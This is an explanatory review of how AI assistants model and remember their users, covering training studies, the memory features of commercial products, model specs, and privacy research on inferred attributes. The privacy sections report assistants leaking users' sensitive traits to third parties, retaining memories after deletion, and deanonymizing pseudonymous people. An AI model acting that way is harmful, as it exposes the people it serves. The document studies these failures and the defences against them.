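Effort combines the number of turns with the length of the messages on both sides. Hidden drafts don't count, because the user doesn't have to read them.

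Zeng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using the larger Qwen3-32B to simulate the user. For mathematics, the table shows the share of problems solved; for coding, the share of unit tests passed; and for writing, the overlap in wording with a reference article.

| Assistant | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
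| CToM without training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| CToM without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |

CToM beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.5 points in mathematics. Changes such as planning and revising before answering produced 3.7 of those points without any training in prediction. Training in prediction added the remaining 1.8, which is about the size of the standard error. The effect is probably still real, because this training raised the score in all three subjects, both with and without the effort penalty. In coding, CToM's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

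With training in prediction, CToM also needed 8% fewer replies from the user in coding and 17% fewer in writing than it did without that training. The ordinary assistants needed fewer replies than either version because they stopped after the first program or article and never used the user's feedback.

In mathematics, the simulated user knows the correct answer and objects to wrong ones. To predict its reply, the assistant mostly has to check its own work, which may have little to do with understanding a person. Writing is a better test because the user knows things about the desired article that the request leaves out. On writing tasks, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies was 35.8 out of 100 with training in prediction and 15.8 without it. But the assistant may have learned how one language model plays a user, and real people's replies vary much more.

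CToM had no direct incentive to ask questions, and after training it asked none in mathematics and very few in coding. In writing, questions still made up about a third of its actions. When the researchers added a bonus for varying its actions, questions stayed frequent in all three subjects, but scores fell in each.

The bonus rewarded variety whether or not a question was worth asking, so this doesn't show that questions are useless. A competition math problem is already fully specified, so asking about it uses up a turn and reveals nothing. Unlike REVOIR, CToM doesn't predict the reply to a question before asking it, so it can't compare what different questions would reveal. Zeng and colleagues suggest extending prediction to the choice of questions.

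### Rewarding the whole conversation

An assistant can also learn to ask without predicting replies or storing a profile. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for where the conversation goes next. During training, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply:

value of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task score + interactivity − length penalty)

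In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes a program that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never wanted. CollabLLM asks about such choices first. The ordinary model's answer scores higher when only the next reply is judged, because it looks more complete, but the question scores higher when the judgement is based on simulated continuations of the conversation.

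Wu and colleagues tested this with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the original model, the original with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and CollabLLM. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than the original model's users and spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the prompted version "asked me the same questions over and over."

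CollabLLM did not fully learn when to ask for clarification. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also asked in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%.

### Why the results differ

The closest comparison is between CollabLLM and Gong and colleagues' study. Both modified Llama 3.1 8B, and Gong and colleagues used CollabLLM's coding and editing tests. They trained the model on theory-of-mind stories, which taught it to answer questions about where a character thinks an object is, and found no significant gain on those tests. CollabLLM's best version raised the share of working programs from 9.3% to 14.0% and also improved document editing. CollabLLM learned which replies lead users towards what they want, and CToM learned what users object to in a draft. Neither has to represent a belief explicitly, but both were trained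 on tasks close to an assistant's actual work.

A good model of the user also helps only if the user has information that the assistant lacks. A physics question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so Gong and colleagues' techniques had little to improve. Their counselling results fit this explanation, since a good counselling reply depends much more on the person. ToM-SWE's largest gain came on vague requests with a long history, where memory could supply information that the assistant could not infer. With a new user, an assistant has to infer that information or ask for it.

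The third difference is who the users were. The largest gain, from 18.1% to 59.7%, came with simulated users who had unusually consistent habits. CToM has not been tested with people, and Zeng and colleagues call such a test the most important next step. Among the studies with real participants, Gong and colleagues found no significant preference, and the ToM-SWE study had no control group. The CollabLLM study found a clear benefit, although CollabLLM was trained with the kind of role-playing simulator that gave Suh and colleagues' assistant no advantage with people. CollabLLM's participants rated a whole conversation with one assistant, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at each turn. A question that helps later in the conversation would look better when people rate the whole conversation.

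Researchers could run a similar test on ToM-SWE with little extra work. They could have the system hide a random half of its suggestions from the developer and the coding agent, and count how often developers then had to correct the code.

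## What assistants on the market use

ToM-SWE keeps a profile of each developer, and the best-known commercial assistants now keep something similar for their users. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describe in some detail what these products store, but disclose much less about how a model reasons from it.

### What the products store

The simplest user model is one that users write themselves. In ChatGPT's custom instructions, users tell it what it should know about them and how it should respond. In April 2024, OpenAI added saved memories, short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes left out whatever came up without such a cue and tended to go out of date.

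A year later, OpenAI introduced a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories without the user asking. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a much more capable version, released in June 2026. It also revises memories as time passes, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026.

Users can read and correct a summary of these memories. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and the sources listed below a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also use files and connected accounts such as Gmail.

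Claude's memory is easier to inspect. Since August 2026, it has consisted of short text files, one per topic, which Claude updates during a chat. They cover topics such as the user's role, current projects, colleagues and preferred communication style. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that users can see everything Claude remembers and edit or delete any of it. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religious beliefs. It never stores some information, such as government ID numbers, even if the user asks it to.

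Google relies more on what people already keep in their accounts. In January 2026 it gave paying subscribers in the US access to Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. It later extended the feature to free users there, as Google announced in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*. The feature is off by default, and users choose which accounts to connect. In an example from Google that Android Authority repeats, someone asks about tyres, and Gemini finds the exact car in an email and the tyre size in a photo, and considers the person's road trips. Gemini could already recall past conversations, as Peters (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini AI will use what it knows about you*.

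### How stored information reaches the model

A language model can use a memory only if the text is in its context, the material it processes before it replies. A whole inbox doesn't fit there, so the product has to select what to include. Google calls this the context packing problem. ChatGPT looks for relevant memories only when they are likely to improve a response. For example, if someone once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT may consider that when they ask what to have for lunch.

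Claude can also search old conversations. A retrieval system finds relevant passages and adds them to the context. The user can see the search in the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* also describes an older system, still available to Enterprise customers, that condenses past chats into one summary. Claude updates the summary every 24 hours and uses it in every new conversation outside a project.

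OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain on their help pages how their systems determine relevance, how much text they add, or how they handle conflicting memories. This makes poor replies hard to diagnose. The system may have failed to retrieve a memory, or the model may have had it and not used it, just as GPT-5 often didn't use the information it had about Mary and the mouldy chips.

### Memory compared with a cognitive model

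The table compares what the companies have disclosed with the parts of a typical cognitive model.

| Part of a cognitive model | Closest equivalent in the products |
|---|---|
| A set of possible goals | Notes on projects and preferences, but no disclosed list of alternatives |
| A probability for each goal | None disclosed |
| A rule for updating the probabilities | Automatic rewriting of notes, by an undisclosed method |
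| What the user knows or believes | Notes on the user's role and work, but no disclosed record of beliefs |

The missing probabilities matter when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose 10% of users are vegetarian, and 90% of vegetarians' recipe requests are for vegetarian dishes, compared with 10% of everyone else's. One request for a vegetarian recipe raises the probability that the user is vegetarian from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. But if both requests were for the same dinner party, the second adds very little evidence.

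After one request, the note "asked for a vegetarian recipe in May" would be better than "user is vegetarian", which would overstate the evidence, or no note, which would lose it. The model can then draw a conclusion later. Text suits this well because it can record the circumstances as well as the fact. However, a process that condenses many chats could turn the evidence into a conclusion, much as SAMI could turn a birthplace into a home.

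The missing list of goals is less serious, because a language model can generate goals as needed. It may well consider several in its reasoning before it replies, but none of the memory features described here stores those alternatives where a user could see that the assistant was undecided.

The biggest difference is probably that these assistants keep no separate record of what the user believes. Suppose a user thinks a contract is due on Friday, but an unopened email moves the deadline to Wednesday. An assistant with access to the inbox may update its note to Wednesday. To realize that it should warn the user, it also has to represent that the user still believes the deadline is Friday. A capable model might infer this from the unread email, but a memory that stores only current facts wouldn't help it do so.

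### Written guidelines for inferring intentions

Developers also write down how a model should treat people's intentions, then train it to behave that way. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, which it reorganized on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

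*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the spec's central passage. According to that passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model may therefore suggest that someone will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if they had already decided not to send it.

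The Spec also has a new section on memory and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

This last rule is stricter than Bayes' rule. CLIPS treats an instruction as evidence about the person's goal, so strong enough evidence from elsewhere can outweigh the instruction. OpenAI's rule will sometimes prevent useful help, but it protects people with unusual wishes from getting what most people would want instead.

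OpenAI mostly uses examples to show when the model should ask the user. In Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model with permission to pay a supplier's regular bills below $5,000 should do so without asking, unless the supplier's bank details have changed. If a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, it should check with them when they order a chocolate cake, but not when they order cupcakes for their child's class. The model can also act on an assumption and state it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if the user can see and correct this.

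These examples broadly agree with the calculation for Thursday's meeting, in which asking a question is worth more when a mistake would be serious and less when the user could easily correct it. OpenAI doesn't give the model a formula, but one of its examples shows what a formula could add. A user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy.

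Mowshowitz finds this odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with a peanut allergy is unlikely to order it. An inverse planner would treat the order as evidence against the allergy. Suppose the old note makes it 90% likely that the user is allergic, and that allergic people order pad thai one-twentieth as often as others. The order then lowers the probability to 31%. Asking is still clearly right, because a question takes seconds and an allergic reaction could be fatal.

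More broadly, Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A formula would cover those cases, but someone would have to estimate how bad each mistake would be.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position on unstated wishes. It distinguishes what users immediately want from their deeper goals and from the unstated standards they expect a reply to meet. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want. Mowshowitz thinks the main difference is that OpenAI relies more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character.

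Both documents describe how a model should behave when it infers what someone wants, but training has to produce that behaviour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### What product designers want

For *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people who build AI products how they would use theory of mind. In each of 13 two-hour sessions, an engineer and a designer reworked a scenario in which an AI system had misread someone. In one scenario, a boy breaks his mother's favourite china and she shouts that this is why the family can't have nice things. The family's assistant then cancels her husband's order of china for her birthday.

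The researchers drew three recommendations from the sessions. An assistant should consider the social situation, because it shapes what people think and want. It should also track mental states as they change from moment to moment and allow for differences between individuals.

Product memory suits the third recommendation best, because it stores what distinguishes one user from another, but it is less useful for the second. In another scenario, a smart home turns up the lights and plays a burned-out woman's "energize" playlist when she comes home and stands motionless by the door. Even a perfectly accurate memory of her favourite music would not have prevented this.

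The participants typically combined two to five kinds of data, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and heart rate, to interpret such situations. One participant pointed to the computing power needed to collect and clean so much data, and another doubted that a system could process it all and still protect privacy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people objected strongly to home devices that watch and listen continuously, and preferred an AI that used their existing emails and texts. Google has taken roughly the approach they preferred with Gemini, but this leaves out the signals that the woman by the door was giving.

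The study found tensions between the designers' hopes and current practice under all three recommendations. Wang and colleagues conclude that a separate module for inferring mental states is unlikely to be enough, and that theory of mind should be part of everything a product does, with continuous feedback between user and AI. The sessions are good evidence of what designers think their products lack, but weak evidence against inference modules, because nobody built or tested one and the researchers had told participants to ignore practical constraints.

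### Hand-built structure against general learning

Cognitive scientists have offered reasons why their models are hard to use in products. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026) concede that many theories of how people plan and reason about other minds require more time and computation than people have. These theories also don't easily explain how people cope with an enormous, changing set of considerations. Most models based on Rational Speech Acts choose from a fixed list of phrases and meanings, but users can type anything.

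If an assistant considers ten possible meanings of a request and three questions it might ask, it has to generate 30 answers before it can reply in order to simulate the user's answer to each question under each meaning. Doing this for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be expensive. A text memory is cheaper and works with whatever language model the company already has.

General learning may also make the extra structure unnecessary. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that general methods overtake it as computing power grows. ChatGPT's memory has followed this pattern, moving from notes triggered by strong cues to a process that learns from whole conversations. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and its score for following preferences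 from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. But OpenAI's examples of these tests mostly concern what users had already said, so high scores don't show that ChatGPT can infer what they left out.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked about unclear requests, which was a good reason to add a system like REVOIR. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI hasn't disclosed any separate component that calculates the value of asking a question, so general training may have been enough to produce this behaviour.

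It is less clear whether the model pauses at the right times. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests prompts telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to stop for things like irreversible actions or a big change in the task. Developers can also let it ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Questions then hold up less work, so the model should ask more of them.

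Advocates of structure can fairly reply that a language model can now build the structure itself. In one design that Collins and colleagues discuss, a language model translates a description into a small program, and a general method then reasons with the program. LIRAS already infers goals this way. The program needs only what seems relevant, which reduces computation, and the language model can handle wording that nobody listed in advance. Such hybrids also benefit from scale, because a better language model should write better programs.

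Structure still helped GPT-5.4 in the UserHarness tests, but the tests used short stories with clear answers. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the general frameworks they discuss for combining language models with structured reasoning don't yet include people's rich reasoning about other minds.

The case for hybrids is therefore strongest where mistakes are serious and someone needs to check what the assistant assumed, as with a payment to a changed bank account. It is weaker for everyday requests, because language models already interpret them well and their mistakes are usually easy to correct.

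### Partnerships that last for months

Cognitive models are also of little use yet for long collaborations. Collins and colleagues give the example of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who worked together for years. Partners like these develop their own vocabulary and change their goals as they learn. The models in the kitchen and maze experiments worked toward one fixed goal for only a few minutes.

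Commercial assistants already store information over long periods, but that doesn't solve the problem of changing goals. ChatGPT can revise a note about a trip to Singapore because the trip has a date. Someone who spends a year on a novel may start with a thriller and gradually lose interest in the murder plot, with no date to mark the change. An assistant that updates too slowly will keep suggesting suspects, while one that updates too quickly might abandon the plot after one discouraged message. A cognitive model could represent the goal as having some probability of changing each week, but someone would have to estimate that probability, which surely differs between writers.

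People also value a collaboration for more than the finished work. Collins and colleagues want models to account for whether working together feels respectful, dignified or fun. Researchers have begun to model parts of this, such as predicting whether a game will be enjoyable or choosing actions that will cheer someone up. Each model covers only a few considerations and a fairly small set of actions, while a real partnership involves many at once. An assistant could meet OpenAI's three aims for good memory (carrying context forward, following preferences and staying current) and still be tiresome to work with.

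Collins and colleagues propose to study such partnerships with more realistic tasks, such as two people working together on a computer-aided design, and to ask participants whether the collaboration felt fair or dignified as well as measuring the result. AI companies could randomly assign users to have an assistant's memory on or off for a year, then ask both groups the same questions. If users chose the setting themselves, the comparison would be unreliable, because people who already enjoy working with an assistant are probably more likely to leave memory on.

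## What a model of the user reveals

An assistant that remembers its user for a year can also accumulate conclusions the user never stated. Its model of the user includes guesses about why they did things, whereas an address book holds only what someone typed into it. As these guesses improve, the model becomes more useful but also reveals more about the user.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to keep a morning free every three months for a blood test, and to move a meeting that clashes with her yearly eye screening. She never mentions diabetes, but the assistant can infer it the way inverse planning infers a goal, with the condition as the hidden cause and the appointments as the actions. Suppose 5% of users have diabetes, and that regular blood tests are 12 times as common among them as among other users, and eye screenings 6 times as common. The blood tests raise the probability that Maya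 has diabetes from 5% to 39%, and the screening raises it to 79%. The assistant could use this inference to suggest a suitable restaurant.

Harm can occur when the assistant collects Maya's requests, when it infers the condition, when it stores the inference or the evidence for it, and when it discloses the condition while acting for her. A safeguard that works at one of these steps may not work at another.

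### Collection

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user had revealed some within the first 14% of their history.

An assistant's memory also changes what people tell it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users with attributes taken from US Census records. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant that could consult its memory and 80 with one that couldn't. The system kept the same kind of record in both cases, and a language model then tried to infer 24 attributes, such as income and disability, from each record. By the later sessions, the records from the assistant with memory revealed more.

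The assistant's remarks explain most of the difference. If it guesses that Maya has diabetes and tells her a recipe "should suit your diabetes", she may add a detail or let the remark pass. Either way, the guess can enter the record as a fact. In the simulations, 38.1% of replies from assistants with memory mentioned something from an earlier session. Users' opening messages revealed about as much with memory as without. After the assistant had replied, users stated an attribute outright in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without.

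Users will find it hard to stop an assistant from inferring their attributes. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and declining to answer can also be informative. Simulated users told not to state their attributes declined to discuss health insurance more often if they had none, and the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered". These users were language models, but in a pilot with eight people, the assistant also inferred more new attributes about every participant when its memory was on than when it was off.

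### Inference

By 2023, language models could already draw conclusions like the one about Maya. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 520 public Reddit profiles, which the researchers had labelled by hand for eight attributes such as age, income and location. The models saw only the comments. Accuracy reached about 85% for a model's first guess and 95% for its top three, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. One person complained of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed them in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. Standard anonymization tools left many such clues in the text. The labels were the researchers' own judgements, so the 85% partly measures agreement with careful human readers.

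Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 70B guess the country, gender and age group of 1,057 users from their messages, after removing those in which users described their own demographics. They then compared the guesses with what the users had reported about themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Most of the evidence for country and gender appeared in the first 5% of a user's history.

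The errors followed stereotypes. Llama treated technical topics as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. It classified half of the women as men and half of the Pakistani users as living elsewhere, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Maya's assistant could make a similar mistake. Her appointments indicate diabetes with a probability of 79%, so about one in five people with the same appointments doesn't have it. Those people may never learn why their assistant keeps recommending sugar-free desserts.

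In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation. Leaving out a name offers limited protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and Carlini (2026) built an agent that identified the people behind pseudonymous profiles and conversations with high precision.

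### Storage

Products store many of the inferences that assistants make about users, and a stored inference can do more damage than one discarded after a single reply. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five assistants in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with 83 attributes each, revealed the attributes in ordinary conversations, deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory, and then asked the assistants about each attribute. They also pasted in text containing cues such as "remember". Maya might do this by accident if she asked for a summary of an email that ends "remember to fast before your blood test". Finally, they deleted everything,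 waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the four general-purpose assistants; the fifth was Replika, a companion chatbot.

| Assistant | Attributes stored after ordinary chats | Attributes stored after pasted text with cues | Answers that revealed an attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | 3.7% |
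| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | 2.1% |

After ordinary chats, asking the assistants about specific attributes revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of those attributes than the memory pages users can open. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. The audit used only free accounts, and some deleted information might have disappeared after more than 48 hours. Anthropic also replaced Claude's memory in August. Even so, a user who checked the memory page and pressed delete would often have been wrong about what remained.

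An assistant can also store the evidence for a condition without storing its name. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 cases in which no single session reveals the sensitive fact. In one, a user mentions the date of an appointment, then the code used to book it, and later comes across a directory that shows the code belongs to a counselling programme.

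Six memory systems stored such sessions and passed records to a small language model for an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list. The model was told not to volunteer private facts, but it still stated the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the full history. A case counted if this happened in at least two of three attempts. When the researchers replaced the names and codes that linked the records, one system's rate fell from 15.0% to 1.9%, even though the service, place and date were still visible. A filter that checks each note for sensitive words would therefore miss much of the risk, since it could pass Maya's blood tests and her eye screening one at a time.

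### Disclosure in the wrong setting

Maya tells her doctor about her diabetes but may not want her employer's travel coordinator to know. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms people pass it on. A list of forbidden topics can't replace these norms, because the assistant has to tell the clinic about Maya's diabetes but should not tell the coordinator.

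*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on the theory. The assistant's memory contains about 147 attributes for each of ten invented people, who each have about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled which attributes each task required and which would be inappropriate to reveal, and the researchers kept only labels that were the same under three simulated attitudes to privacy. Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the attributes at least once where it shouldn't have and included 56.6% of the details it needed. GPT-4o inappropriately revealed 14.8% but included only 44% of what it needed. Qwen-3 32B inappropriately revealed 69.1%.

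Small risks add up over many messages. If an assistant has a 1% chance of wrongly revealing a fact in each message, its chance of doing so at least once in 40 messages is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's rate of wrongly revealing facts rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It often picked the right subject but gave too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial details it needed, but also 14.3% of those it should have left out.

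GPT-5 supplied the labels, which may have favoured GPT-5. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also points out that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Several newer models almost never name a sensitive fact when their instructions warn against oversharing, but the people they write to can often guess it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, give the example of an assistant that books a hotel for someone with diabetes. The assistant asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the coordinator can infer the diabetes from those requests.

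The researchers combined ten personas, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks. A separate language model read only the assistant's reply and made three guesses about the sender. The table covers only tasks that didn't require the sensitive information. An attribute counts as revealed if any of five replies led to a correct guess. The last column subtracts the rate of correct guesses when the memory contained nothing sensitive.

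| Model, with a privacy warning | Reply named the attribute | Recipient guessed the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Without the warning, GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 10.3% of cases and the recipient guessed it in 40.8%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With the warning, the recipient guessed correctly in 29.4% of cases at low reasoning effort and 28.6% at high effort. These are worst-case figures, because one bad reply in five was enough for a case to count and the guessing model was told to look for private attributes. A busy travel coordinator would probably notice less.

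The coordinator reasons like the pragmatic listener in Rational Speech Acts, who looks for the best explanation of the speaker's words. An assistant that models the coordinator well could check what its draft implies before sending it, and leave out the medication when it asks whether the room has a fridge. Theory of mind can therefore also protect Maya's privacy, if the assistant applies it to the people it writes to as well as to her. Huang and colleagues suggest that a separate model could rewrite replies in this way, but they didn't test one.

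The check matters most when an assistant sends messages without showing them to the user. Jarin and colleagues tested Gemini with prompts designed to draw out memories while it sent emails. Gemini revealed the attribute in question 31.9% of the time, and 71% of all attributes reached an outside recipient at least once.

### Advertisers and other recipients

Maya's information can also reach people her assistant never writes to. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads and posts people see, except conversations about subjects such as health and religion. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisers would not see conversations and that ads would not appear near topics such as health.

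Such rules work only if the company recognizes the topic, which it may miss because Maya talked about her calendar. A system that learned which ads people with similar appointments click on could exploit the pattern without labelling it as a health condition. The advertiser would then learn something about everyone who clicked. By Nissenbaum's standard, this can violate privacy even if no employee reads what Maya wrote, because she shared her appointments to get help with scheduling.

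Chat histories with AI assistants provide a lot of information for this kind of profiling. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT, Google Search and YouTube records of 212 Indian users. Google searches were better for inferring religion and income, while ChatGPT histories were better for inferring age, education and voting preference.

Information about users can also reach others without an advertising deal. Zaman and Garimella note that courts have ordered companies to retain conversation logs. *Position* (2025) cites a news report that about 370,000 conversations with xAI's assistant Grok appeared on Google in 2025.

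### What each safeguard stops

The most restrictive safeguard is to infer only the current goal and then discard it, as CLIPS does with each new maze. The assistant would move Maya's meeting without connecting it to last month's blood test. This stops the assistant from slowly accumulating information about her, but not from drawing inferences within one long conversation. It also loses most of the benefit of memory. In Yang and colleagues' tests, helpfulness averaged 0.94 out of 3 without any history and 1.68 to 1.82 with retrieved memories. The safeguard is better suited to passing states such as frustration or hesitation, because an assistant can respond to them without recording them. Wang and colleagues distinguish these states from the long-term preferences in a user profile.

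Storing the user model on Maya's phone would protect it from a breach at the company and make it harder to use for advertising. Jarin and colleagues suggest this for highly sensitive memories. But it would not stop the email to the travel coordinator. If the language model runs on the company's servers, the phone has to send the relevant memories with each request. A model small enough to run on the phone would avoid that but would probably be less helpful.

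Users can correct a chatbot's model of them if they can read it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, which shows a chatbot's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence level. If the user changes a guess, the chatbot rewrites its answer to match. The dashboard exposes inferences that a list of saved notes would miss, with little loss of helpfulness. But Kaneko and colleagues' results suggest that correcting a guess can itself reveal information about the user. A button labelled "don't use this" would be safer than a field for entering the right answer, provided that the system doesn't treat pressing the button as evidence about the user.

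Deletion can't recall a message that someone has already read, and the audit found that it doesn't always work within the assistant either, but it could at least be more precise. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers attributes from people's posts and cites the posts behind each inference. Removing the cited posts reduced the system's success much more than removing the same number at random. Maya could use such a tool to delete her eye screening and keep the rest of her calendar.

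Limiting what the assistant may say has worked best so far. Kaneko and colleagues told their assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them. The record then revealed roughly as much as it did without memory, and most of the gain in quality from memory remained. Anonymizing the users' messages or the stored summaries reduced quality much more.

Yang and colleagues compared five safeguards using the same small model. The table shows the results for A-Mem, the memory system with the highest disclosure rate.

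| Safeguard | Cases with disclosure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking or generalizing personal details | 0% | 5.2% |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% |
| Checking the reply before sending it | 0% | 27.8% |

The stronger instruction added little, probably because the model already had one. The gain from checking the reply came mostly from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, so checking may not be the pure improvement it appears to be. The checker also received a description of what each task permitted. A real assistant would have to work out what is permitted, which is the hard part of contextual integrity.

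Developers can train models to respect context when sharing information about a user. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained this way revealed fewer than 5% of attributes inappropriately after 48 CIMemories tasks, compared with about 26% before training. Later training can undo such gains, since *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can lead it to share private memories in inappropriate contexts.

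When an accommodation would reveal something about the user, Huang and colleagues recommend that the assistant explain the risk and ask first. Maya may well decide that the fridge is worth the risk.

### What data protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferences as well as facts that people supply. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, for example by predicting their health, preferences or behaviour. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. Maya's calendar could therefore count as health data, at least once an assistant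 uses it to infer diabetes. The GDPR also gives her rights to see, correct and erase her data, and to object to profiling for direct marketing.

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lists inferences that a business draws to build a profile as personal information. But its right to deletion applies to information collected from the consumer, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to delete its own inferences.

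People can't easily use these rights on a memory they can't see. Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators make providers disclose all the information about a user that can influence an assistant's later behaviour, and ensure that deleted information can't return in its replies. An explicit user model would make this easier. A company could show Maya the line "diabetes: 79%" and the two appointments behind it, whereas it can't easily list everything a neural network might infer from her calendar. But that line would also be much easier to steal or sell than a year of appointments.

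## How a model of the user can be used to manipulate

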